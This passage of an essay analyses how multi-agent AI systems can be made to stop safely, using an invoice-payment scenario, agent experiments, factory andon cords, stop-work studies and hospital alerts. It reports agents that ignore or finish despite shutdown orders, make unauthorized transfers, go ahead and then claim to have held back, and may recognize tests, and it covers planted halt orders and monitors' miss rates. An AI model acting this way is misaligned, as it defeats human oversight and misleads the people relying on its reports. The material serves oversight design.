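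Instructions also seem to work better when they say what to do after a failed check. In a set of genetics tasks with a full protocol, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases. When the instructions gave only the thresholds, correct stops on the first attempt fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The drop came from one kind of check, where correct stops fell from four out of six to none. The invoice agents might therefore do better with "report unexplained changes to bank details, and do not pay until someone has confirmed them" than with only "report unexplained changes to bank details".

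In other experiments, models also failed to act on their own judgements. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models kept querying a source after judging its results useless. They became more likely to leave the source as useless results accumulated, but only when the program disabled the tool after five such judgements. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes coding agents that said the code needed no further changes but edited it in the same turn.

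### Stopping before the commit action

In the AgentAbstain tests, agents did not take more care when an action had consequences. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

The next table covers all the runs in which the agent should have held back.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked a question | 60% |
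| Held back without clearly refusing | 18% |
| Went ahead | 20% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 3% |

An agent in the second row stops working without alerting anyone. It does no damage, but nobody comes to help. The behavior in the last row is rare but more dangerous, because a person who reads only the agent's final message would believe nothing had happened. It was more common in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, occurring in about one in ten of their runs on tasks that changed something.

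Liu and colleagues give several examples of agents that acted before objecting. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. In another test, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

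Some of these failures come from doing things in the wrong order. An agent that looked for a new flight before cancelling the old one would find the problem while the customer still had a seat. The delay buffer described earlier would also leave time for a late objection.

Keeping checks in the right order is harder when several agents share a task. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a document that needs a security review before it leaves the company. One agent records that the approval is missing. A later message describes the review as a formality, and the last agent acknowledges the missing approval but sends the document anyway. In the invoice job, the payment tool itself could block payments to any account with an unexplained change, so the check would apply however the agents described it to each other.

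### Obeying an order to stop

The agents on the remaining nineteen branches have seen nothing wrong, so they depend on an outside order to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested such orders on agents doing a routine server health check. After the first or second command, the agent received an instruction to halt.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. In 20 of them, the order to stop appeared in command output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it but finished the health check anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in command output.

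These models are old, and 20 runs is a small sample. A later experiment in the same paper added newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in every run, while the other five models each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a halt order in command output, because anyone who can edit a file the agent reads can put one there. An agent that obeys such orders is easy to sabotage. A fair test has to let the agent find out who sent the order.

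*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of software work. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time in all three.

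The researchers also ran the requests without a signature check, and planted 32 false requests for each model in files and query results. The table shows the results for the benchmark where compliance was worst.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
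| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify halt requests, most models either ignore too many genuine ones or obey too many planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but also most of the planted ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests, but also 23% of the genuine ones. Once it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request on this benchmark. A company that wants its agents to obey halt orders should give them a reliable way to recognize genuine ones.

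The wording of the request also mattered. Some agents treated a warning that they had nearly used up their budget as a reason to hurry, although the same message told them to stop. "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget," Kimi K3 wrote. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to comply simply issued their next command instead of refusing, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would miss them.

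These low failure rates may make the models look more reliable than they are. Each test records a reply to one request, and the agent has no chance to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. When Biyani and colleagues asked other models to judge the transcripts, they rated those from the two benchmarks about 95% likely to be tests, so the agents may have recognized the tests too. The developer sessions looked much more like real use, and failures there were still uncommon.

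### Enforcing the stop

Even a 1% failure rate is high when the agent has access to a bank account. The alternative is to stop the agent without relying on it to stop itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which an ordinary program then carries out. Someone can stop that program by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

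Munirathinam built a simple version, a program that scans every tool's output for a halt order and ends the run when it finds one. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the agents themselves decided whether to stop. It stopped none of the 60 runs that contained no order. The perfect score is built into the design, because the model gets no further turn in which to ignore the order. But the program ends the run on any halt order in the right format, so it would need a signature check to resist planted ones.

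An enforced stop can still fail if the program ends the agent but not the work the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The program immediately reported that it had aborted, but the command finished and took effect in all three trials.

A stop can also be invisible to the user. In one of the collections that Wang and colleagues studied, the model provider's content filter ended the orchestrator's work in 26 of 58 failed runs. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If the invoice system did the same, the company might receive a report that looked complete for a batch that had stopped halfway.

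### Choosing how much to halt

These experiments test only whether an agent stops its own work. There seems to be no published experiment on whether an agent can judge which other branches should also halt. For example, an agent that correctly holds one suspicious payment may not know whether the other nineteen branches should hold theirs.

The nearest evidence concerns choices within a single agent's task. In 18 of the DMAIC-Bench tasks, a failed check ruled out one analysis but left another way to continue, so the agent had to abandon part of the work and keep the rest. The agent completed the alternative route in only 6 of 234 first attempts, and in 216 it went on with the analysis the check had ruled out. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests a related skill by having users add to, revise or retract a request while an agent is working on a website. Neither benchmark tests whether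 an agent can decide what other agents should do.

AgentAbstain's paired design would suit a test of how much an agent halts. An orchestrator could receive the same report of a changed bank account twice, once with a normal sign-in log and once with signs of a stolen password. It should hold one payment in the first case and the payments in all twenty batches in the second. Scoring the two cases together would penalise an orchestrator that always halts everything as much as one that always halts a single branch.

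For now, the surrounding software often determines what stops. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes 16 agents working independently on a supercomputer. When the supervisor stopped one that someone had tampered with, the other 15 finished their work. When the supervisor found tampering in one part of a physics simulation, the entire simulation stopped, because its parts can't run without each other. The engineers had built that difference into the way they launched the two jobs.

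In other systems, a pause may stop less than the people in charge expect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, an action on a parallel branch could go ahead during the pause, and a person who then rejected the request would be too late to prevent that action.

Khan used 1,000 randomly generated workflows to test which actions such a pause stops in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request still ran. The pause stopped all 363 actions that depended on the approval and all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps.

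The problem arises only when a model requests a sensitive action and another action at the same time. GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs on tasks designed to allow it, and some newer models almost never did. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not arise.

The invoice job would create the same conditions even if the model did nothing to cause them, because the orchestrator starts all twenty branches together. If the first branch paused to ask a person about the changed account, the others could keep paying while that person investigated. Khan proposes a separate program that every outside action has to pass through, which can hold the other branches' payments until someone decides.

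## Who may stop the work, and whether they do

A program that can hold every payment is useful only if somebody triggers it, and people who have the power to stop work often don't. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reported that workers pulled the andon cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan.

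Ford had installed similar cords, so the hardware can't explain the difference. Formal authority, practical ability and willingness are worth separating. A worker has formal authority if the rules allow them to stop the line. Practical ability depends on whether the cord is within reach and works, and whether anyone comes when it is pulled. Willingness is whether a worker who sees a fault pulls the cord.

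Formal authority is the easiest to grant, but it may achieve little alone. CCPS (2018), a chemical engineers' body for process safety, describes a hazardous plant whose written procedures let operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without approval. The training materials covered this clearly, and the operators confirmed in interviews that they knew it. An explosion still injured people at the plant. The case summary cites managers' failure to support the operators' authority, and investigations that undermined the shutdown process.

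### 2,000 pulls against two

Consultants still repeat the comparison between Toyota and Ford, but Schifferes's article gives no source for either count and doesn't explain how the counts were made. The article appeared on the BBC's website on 27 February 2007, although Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* dates it to 2008.

Another figure for Georgetown is more than ten times as high. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites 5,000 pulls a day, a figure from Toyota's virtual tour of the plant. The plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, so that is 2.5 pulls per vehicle. The BBC's figure works out at one pull for every five vehicles, assuming a five-day week at the same output.

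A rough check against Flinchbaugh's data on Toyota favours the higher figure. If each worker pulls the cord about once in 92 cars, a plant with 200 to 500 stations should have between two and five pulls per car. Schifferes may have received a count for only one part of the plant, or of only the pulls that stopped the line, but both explanations are guesses.

Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. Most pulls never stop the line, and many concern minor problems. The Detroit News' *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* describes a Georgetown worker who pulled the cord because a patch was blocking the holes for some clips. The number of pulls also depends on how many problems occur and what share of them workers report. Miller quotes Taiichi Ohno as saying that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad, and a count of pulls doesn't show which.

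Still, Lean Blog is surely right that nobody believes Ford had a thousand times fewer problems. Schifferes doesn't say how many trucks Dearborn was building, but no plausible difference in output would explain so large a difference in reported problems. Most of the gap probably came from problems that workers saw and did not report.

A company that uses agents can measure this more directly. If it plants fifty unexplained account changes in a test batch and its agents report ten, it knows they miss or ignore most such changes. It could not learn this by counting alarms from real invoices, because nobody knows how many real anomalies there were.

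### What went wrong at Dearborn

Schifferes blamed "generations of mistrust" between Ford's workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker gave Graban a fuller account in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened. It also created team leaders who did not work at a station, so they were free to respond when someone pulled the cord.

Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a plant that built the same trucks without such team leaders. The company would eliminate the role unless the comparison showed that it improved output and quality. Liker thinks the mistrust was real but not the whole explanation. He says the old culture prevailed, including a seniority system that let workers bid for jobs or bump others out of them. He believes the approach would have worked with more time but admits he can't prove it.

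This account is one expert's recollection, retold by a consultant who sells advice on workplace culture. If it is accurate, Dearborn's workers had formal authority from the start to stop the line, but their ability to do so in practice depended on a role that the company was already threatening to cut. Graban writes in a later post that the role disappeared.

Flinchbaugh's thesis described this danger nine years before the BBC's article. In the first days after a plant introduces the cord, downtime rises because the line now stops for problems that workers used to fix elsewhere. Managers come under pressure to reduce downtime, and the quickest way is to give up the cord. Flinchbaugh calls this a balancing loop because it returns downtime to its old level.

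A slower loop works in the opposite direction. Each pull of the cord reveals a problem, which no longer stops the line once someone removes its cause. Downtime falls, the pressure eases, and workers have more reason to keep pulling. Eventually the plant settles at a lower level of downtime. When downtime rises again, people use the cord to find out why instead of abandoning it.

Flinchbaugh calls the period just after launch the "critical moment". To get through it, a plant has to solve problems quickly, and its managers have to ease the pressure on output until the solutions take effect.

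The loops are a diagram of causes and effects with no measurements behind them, but an invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose a plant loses three hours a week to faults under its old system. With the cord it loses five hours in the first week, and problem-solving then cuts the loss by 10% a week. The plant loses less time each week than it used to from the sixth week, but it hasn't made up the extra hours lost at the start until the twelfth. A finance department that added up the losses after two months would conclude that the cord had failed.

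The rules in Flinchbaugh's own factory design include some of this pressure. A team may shut down the line to solve a quality problem only if it is still meeting its quota. The team therefore has less authority to stop the line on a bad day, when it may have more need to.

### Two studies of workers who stop

Workers who stop a job also have to deal with the people around them. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They concluded that whether a worker stops an unsafe task depends on circumstances as well as willingness.

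Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) followed up on the earlier study in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*. They summarize the obstacles it found to stopping work as including fear of how others will respond, disagreement about the risk, doubts about a worker's credibility, and job security. Support from managers and colleagues made stopping easier, as did a procedure or official policy that a worker could cite as the reason.

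Their own fieldwork gave very different results. Havinga spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all. On more than half the days, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They usually returned the job to the dispatch office with a note of what the next crew would need. The operators didn't see this as a safety decision, or as much of a decision at all.

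The reasons were practical. Another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or the repair would cut off many customers' water around dinner time.

Written procedures rarely led crews to stop work. All but one of the crews said that a checklist they had filled in that day included an item that was impossible to carry out. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank, and some put a cross beside it, but they all did the work in much the same way. They thought the next crew would face the same conditions, so stopping would only delay the job.

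The researchers saw one exception. A job turned out to be inside a rail corridor, where crews need a railway observer. The operator called the dispatch office and a supervisor without opening the checklist, because he already knew the requirement. Stopping made a difference here because someone could arrange for an observer and a crew could then do the job more safely.

The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish, or considered not finishing, at the assigned time with its usual members. Many such cases have little to do with danger. The gas workers discussed unsafe tasks, and people in a focus group probably remember an argument with a supervisor better than a routine phone call. Havinga and David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, both appeared on *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of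 the podcast The Safety of Work. Provan acknowledged that the earlier team never observed a stop as it happened. Havinga accepted that every organization probably has some difficult stops as well as many easy ones.

The water utility also made stopping unusually easy, because the dispatch office expected some jobs to come back and nobody demanded a justification. According to Provan, the gas workers had a further reason to keep working, because they had to explain a stop to a supervisor or a call centre.

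But pressure also made the water crews less willing to stop when customers had no water, when stopping would leave an open hole in the street, or when no replacement crew was free for an urgent job. Stopping was easy for them mostly because it had minor consequences and someone else could finish the work. A gas worker who refuses a task that nobody else can do more safely is in a much harder position.

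This also explains why the studies differ on procedures. A worker can cite a written rule in an argument, but the rule doesn't provide the missing observer or tool. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with six people in dangerous industries in western Canada. Paperwork and the risk of a reprimand made formal schemes counterproductive, while workers prevented accidents by casually warning each other. Six interviews are very few, but the result fits both larger studies.

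### Alerts in a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle copied Toyota's cord more directly. Its staff can raise a Patient Safety Alert when they see an error or a danger to a patient. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, the organization's own account, says that in a survey begun in 2002, most employees expected punishment or dismissal if they reported their own mistakes. Executives worried that errors were so common that the hospital would never be able to restart work.

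At first, only "significant" events counted as alerts. Staff and executives often disagreed about what was significant, and their arguments delayed the response. In February 2005 the hospital began accepting every concern about a patient's safety or well-being as an alert and sorting alerts by colour. About 1% are red, the most serious kind, and 8% are orange. The rest are yellow and might concern an outdated sandwich or a faulty elevator.

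In one early case, a stop widened step by step. A nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests that the protocol required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to start the treatment anyway. She instead called the chief of cancer services, who confirmed that the tests were necessary. When the doctor then phoned and abused her, she called the chief again. He raised an alert, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. The nurse had held back only her own next action, and someone with more authority then stopped the doctor's work without having to stop other patients' treatment.

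In another case, from 2003, formal authority was not enough to stop a misread prescription. A doctor wrote the prescription with an unclear dose and an abbreviation that a hospital accreditation body had warned against. The pharmacist read 25 milligrams as 75, and the frail patient died soon after taking the drug. The hospital's investigation concluded that a clerk, the pharmacist and a nurse should each have stopped the order. When the doctor later showed the prescription to colleagues, about half also read the dose as 75.

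Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that staff raised their 50,000th alert in September 2014 and were averaging 879 a month by the end of that year. Reporting must have increased considerably, since 50,000 alerts over about twelve years is roughly 350 a month. But if the shares of each colour stayed the same, only about nine alerts a month were red. Staff are also obliged to report dangers, according to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, so the total partly reflects a duty. The total is good evidence that people will report problems in large numbers, but weak evidence about how often they stop treatment or whether patients are safer.

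Other stops leave no record. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, staff in Romanian hospitals described informal rules for stopping when two pieces of information, such as a label and a chart, don't match. In one case, laboratory staff withdrew samples because the labels didn't match the register. These episodes ended as prevented errors and never entered the incident system. A workplace with few formal stops may therefore have many informal ones, which is another reason for caution about Dearborn's two pulls a week.

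### What carries over to agents

Agents can also have the authority to stop work without the ability to do so. A prompt can tell an invoice agent to stop when bank details look wrong, but the agent also needs a working command that halts its branch. In the agent frameworks Khan tested, a pause could leave parallel branches free to act, so an agent with permission to stop the work could have no effective way to do it.

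The gas workers' fears don't apply to an agent, which has no job to lose and no colleagues who might shun it. Some of Virginia Mason's staff had stopped reporting because nothing happened when they did. An agent is unlikely to be discouraged in this way, because it usually starts a job with no memory of earlier alarms.

The people who run the agents do remember, though, and they feel the pressure that Flinchbaugh described. A manager who sees idle branches can have someone reword the prompt or raise an alarm threshold in minutes, without persuading workers to change their habits. The balancing loop could therefore undo a new stopping rule faster in an agent system than in a factory. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance how long it will try the rule and recording which faults the stops uncovered.

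Training might affect an agent in much the same way that a foreman affects a worker. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the agent finishes without doing harm, −k if it finishes and does harm, and 0 if it stops. If p is the chance that going on will do harm, the average score for going on is:

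(1 − p) − kp

This is greater than zero whenever p is below 1/(1 + k). If the score ignores harm, so that k = 0, continuing scores higher than stopping unless harm is certain. The threshold calculated earlier for halting an invoice branch was a 10% risk, and for an agent to stop at that point, k has to be 9. A grader that checks only whether the agent finished is worse, because it also gives harmful attempts a score of 1.

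Some of the 2026 experiments fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly far more often once Peng and colleagues' prompt counted a justified stop as success, so it could evidently already recognize many of the situations that called for one. The explanation also fits the agents that hurried when a shutdown request mentioned their budget.

The idea that rewards for completion make agents reluctant to stop is plausible but still unproven, and some results count against it. The same prompt made no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newest models also obeyed nearly every shutdown request they could verify, so they have no general reluctance to leave a task unfinished. None of these experiments changed how a model was trained, so they can't separate the effect of rewards from other causes, such as a poor grasp of the rules. A direct test would train two copies of one model, reward justified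 stops in only one, and compare how each handles pairs of tasks like AgentAbstain's.

The lesson from the water crews seems to carry over better. They stopped readily because they had somewhere to send the job. An invoice agent can have the same option if its instructions treat "send this invoice to a person who can call the supplier" as a normal way to finish. The person has to be able to do something the agent can't. Another agent with the same model and database access would be stuck too, as the next crew would be if it got the same impossible checklist.

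### Who should be able to halt what

One possible rule for the invoice job lets any agent halt its own branch and request a wider halt. The wider halt takes effect only after a second signal or a decision by a higher authority. The nurse in Seattle did roughly this when she withheld a treatment and called the chief. The rule would also cause little disruption, because most alarms would idle only one branch.

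It also matches what each party knows. Havinga and colleagues attribute the water crews' power to stop a job mainly to their direct view of it. A branch agent has a similar view of its own invoices, but it can't see the other nineteen batches. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes a hospital-wide "stand-down" over bloodstream infections, announced after the hospital's monthly figures rose far above their normal range. A nurse treating one infected patient would be unlikely to see that pattern.

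The most serious objection to waiting for a second signal is that the other branches go on paying in the meantime. In the earlier example, a faulty database had an 80% chance of causing a second report within half an hour. If the chance of that report arriving is the same each minute until it comes, the nineteen branches keep paying for about 15 minutes on average before it arrives or the diagnosis ends, and together they lose about $9,400.

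Holding their payments from the first alarm would cost $190 in missed discounts. If the chance of a database fault is 2%, waiting costs about the same on average. If the chance is higher, holding immediately is cheaper. Even at 2%, a company might prefer a certain loss of $190 to a small chance of losing thousands.

The rule should therefore also require that a request for a wider halt immediately hold the payments of every branch that shares the suspect resource, for up to half an hour. A second signal or a person can turn the hold into a full halt.

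The hold should begin without waiting for agreement that the alarm is serious, because Virginia Mason lost time arguing about that. *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill*, an advice article for construction managers in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, also recommends that crews stop first and notify supervisors afterwards, because having to ask permission weakens the authority to stop.

The addition makes needless stops more disruptive. At the alarm rate assumed earlier, the twenty branches raise two alarms an hour. If every alarm held all payments for half an hour, payments could go out only about 37% of the time. If only one alarm in ten concerned a shared resource, and only those triggered a hold, payments could go out about 90% of the time. The agent therefore has to report what the problem involves, such as the supplier database or a single blurred invoice, which is easier to judge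 than how serious the problem is. The company should also check whether rewarding stops makes its agents too cautious, as the new prompt did with Astra.

Anyone who can send the company an invoice could also exploit the hold, by hiding text in the invoice that imitates a problem with the database. One such invoice every half hour could keep payments on hold all day, which would cost the company discounts and annoy its suppliers. Requiring a second signal keeps this from becoming a full halt, but only if the signal comes from a source the attacker can't influence. If two branch reports were enough, the attacker could cause a full halt by sending two invoices. A separate program that queries the database's change log is a better source, and it can also end the hold early when it finds nothing wrong.

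When a branch has made several false requests, it is safer to keep the hold available and have a person find out why the requests keep coming than to ignore the branch. An attacker could also take advantage of a company that ignores repeated requests, by sending false alarms until it stopped listening and then changing the account.

Someone also has to be able to reject a request. At Virginia Mason, alerts were easy to raise, but an executive who disagreed with one could not dismiss it alone. The decision went to Cathie Furman, the senior vice president for quality, and then to the chief executive if she was unsure. The nurse's call also bypassed the doctor whose order she was questioning. An orchestrator should likewise be unable to reject a request that concerns its own plan or instructions.

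For the invoice job, these arguments lead to the following division.

| | May do alone | Needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Branch agent | Halt its own branch, and hold payments for up to half an hour wherever the suspect resource is in use | To halt any other branch completely |
| Orchestrator | Halt any branch it started, along with its dependents | To reject a request about its own plan |
| Separate monitoring program | End a hold if its check finds nothing wrong | To turn a hold into a full halt, which takes a branch's report as well as the program's own finding |
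| Person on call | Halt anything, or reject a branch's request | To reject a request about that person's own instructions |

Other jobs may justify letting a single agent stop all work. Havinga and colleagues cite research from 1987 on aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking crew members may suspend flight operations. A short delay in stopping can kill someone there, while a needless halt usually only wastes time. Agents that control heavy machinery could be in a similar position. If no equivalent of a payment hold can contain the danger, and stopping is itself safe, an alarm from any one of them should be enough to stop them all.

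## Who is called, and what happens if nobody answers

The person on call can halt anything, but only after answering. On Toyota's line someone answers within seconds, partly because calls take up so little of a team leader's time. A rough estimate from Flinchbaugh's figures is that a team of eight makes a call about every 20 minutes, with each worker pulling the cord about once in 92 cars and a car arriving every 103 seconds. If a call takes a minute, calls fill about 5% of the leader's day.

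A group leader oversees three or four of these teams. Their segment of the line stops about twice an hour, when a team leader hasn't solved a problem in time. Flinchbaugh compares the group leader to the president of a small company, with the segment upstream as its supplier and the one downstream as its customer. Serious problems therefore go to someone nearby with the authority to fix them.

When plants install the cord without this support, workers tend to stop using it. In *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?*, a column for the Lean Enterprise Institute, Ballé (2017) says that in most companies he has seen try the cord, calls soon overwhelm the local managers, responses slow down, and the workers stop signalling.

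Ballé contrasts this with an electronics company whose machines stopped only after about ten faulty parts in a row. The chief executive wanted them to stop at every defect, and the maintenance department replied that the plant would come to a standstill. The company's lean director then picked three machines, set them to stop at every defect, and had the whole maintenance team work on nothing else for a week. The team fixed the obvious problems, then the harder ones, until the three machines could run at their normal pace under the strict rule. It then moved to the next three, and eventually covered the whole hall.

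The story has no figures or company name, so it is more illustration than evidence. Ballé also warns that the method is harder to use with people, who may ask why their colleagues get more attention, but agents won't object. A company with 200 branches could turn on its strictest alarms for ten of them, remove the causes of the calls, and then add ten more.

### How many people two hundred branches need

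Suppose the invoice company has grown to 200 branches, each still raising 0.1 alarms an hour. That makes 20 calls an hour. If each call takes fifteen minutes, they add up to five hours of work every hour, which would keep five people busy without a break. Calls don't arrive evenly, so the company needs at least six people, because five would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, uses a standard queueing formula for the average wait:

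W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of calls per hour, c the number of people, μ the number of calls each person can clear in an hour, and P the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. With six people, P is 0.59 and the wait is 0.59 / (24 − 20) hours, or 8.8 minutes. The table gives results for larger teams.

| People on call | Share of time they are busy | Average wait | Calls still waiting after ten minutes |
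|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 8.8 minutes | 30% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.4 minutes | 9% |
| 8 | 63% | 50 seconds | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 seconds | 0.1% |

Adding a seventh person cuts the average wait by almost three quarters. But a manager who saw six people busy 83% of the time might think the team was about the right size, and one who saw ten people busy half the time might want to shrink it. Toyota's team leaders would look idle, because they are busy 5% of the time.

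With only four people, the queue would grow by four calls an hour as long as the branches kept working and making calls. If each branch halts until someone answers, the queue stops growing once about 40 of the 200 branches are idle, because an idle branch makes no calls. The queue then looks stable, although a fifth of the work has stopped.

Besanson compares the wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo it without rising costs. In his example, any purchase order above €50,000 waits up to ten minutes for a person and is refused if nobody responds. Comparing the average wait with that limit can mislead, because with six people answering, the average is 8.8 minutes but 30% of calls wait longer than ten. Refusing those requests would shorten the queue for the others, but by the same model about 7% of requests would still be refused only because nobody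 had looked at them.

Larger teams need proportionally fewer spare staff. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites Halfin and Whitt's result that the number of spare staff grows with the square root of the load. Enough work for five people requires about two more. If the company had 2,000 branches, there would be enough work for 50 people, and with about seven spare staff, callers would wait half a minute on average. Ten separate teams of seven would cost more and answer more slowly.

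That advantage depends on everyone being able to answer every call. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that the bottleneck is usually a few senior reviewers or specialists. If only two people may confirm a supplier's new bank account, the company has to base its calculation on those two.

The timing of agents' questions can also affect the load. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for missing information themselves, do other work, or ask a busy person. An agent with plenty of other work may do best by asking early, since it loses little while it waits. But if every agent does that, the person gets more questions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When calls exceed it, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

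### When every branch calls at once

The formula assumes that calls are independent, which fails when one event triggers many calls. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests created a backlog that delayed some answers.

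The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually paused the service. Fortune (2025) quotes the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars.

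Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Nobody outside the company can tell how close those assistants are to their limit on a normal day. Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

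The invoice company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the supplier database became corrupted and all 200 branches called about it, seven people would need more than seven hours to clear the 50 hours of calls, and they would mostly be answering the same question. A program should therefore group calls that name the same resource, so that one person can handle them together and see at once how many branches are affected.

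Waymo's remedies were to sort requests by priority and to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can proceed "more decisively". The second reduces calls by letting the cars decide more for themselves. That is reasonable for a dark traffic light, where the safe behaviour is well known, but would be a poor way to handle an unexplained bank account.

### Letting an AI answer first

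An AI responder could settle most calls before they reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for its coding agents. In a typical batch of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no permission. The reviewer, a separate agent, approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached the user.

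The invoice company might not do as well as OpenAI, because its calls concern anomalies and OpenAI's mostly concern routine commands. Suppose the responder settles four calls in five. The remaining four an hour would fill one person's time, and a team of two would answer after five minutes on average. But these are the harder calls, and if they take half an hour each, the company needs four people to keep the average wait under three minutes, compared with seven before.

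The responder's authority to decide alone should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It can safely refuse anything, since a wrong refusal only delays a payment. It can also request a clearer copy of an invoice or find a change form that a clerk filed in the wrong place. It should not release money to a new account on its own judgement, because the money may be lost if it is wrong. The automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent has similar limits. It can approve many risky commands, but its designers intended it never to approve some, such as those that send secrets to an outside address.

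A responder that runs on the same model as the agent may also accept the bad explanation that satisfied the agent, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents on the same model tend to fail together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial defence, in which the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving. The reviewer did worse when the engineers included the explanations and the results of the commands.

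Even so, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. An invoice responder could make the same mistake with an instruction to "pay everything due by Friday". OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of comparable synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this reviewer does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

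Besanson would rather not use a language model for such checks, because it's slow and brings back the unpredictability the checks are meant to control. He is surely right about rules like "no payment to an account changed without a record", which an ordinary program can check exactly. An AI responder is more useful for calls that no fixed rule covers. It should have evidence that the agent lacked, such as the archive of change forms, which would help more than running it on a different model with the same database.

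### How often agents ask, and whether anyone reads the request

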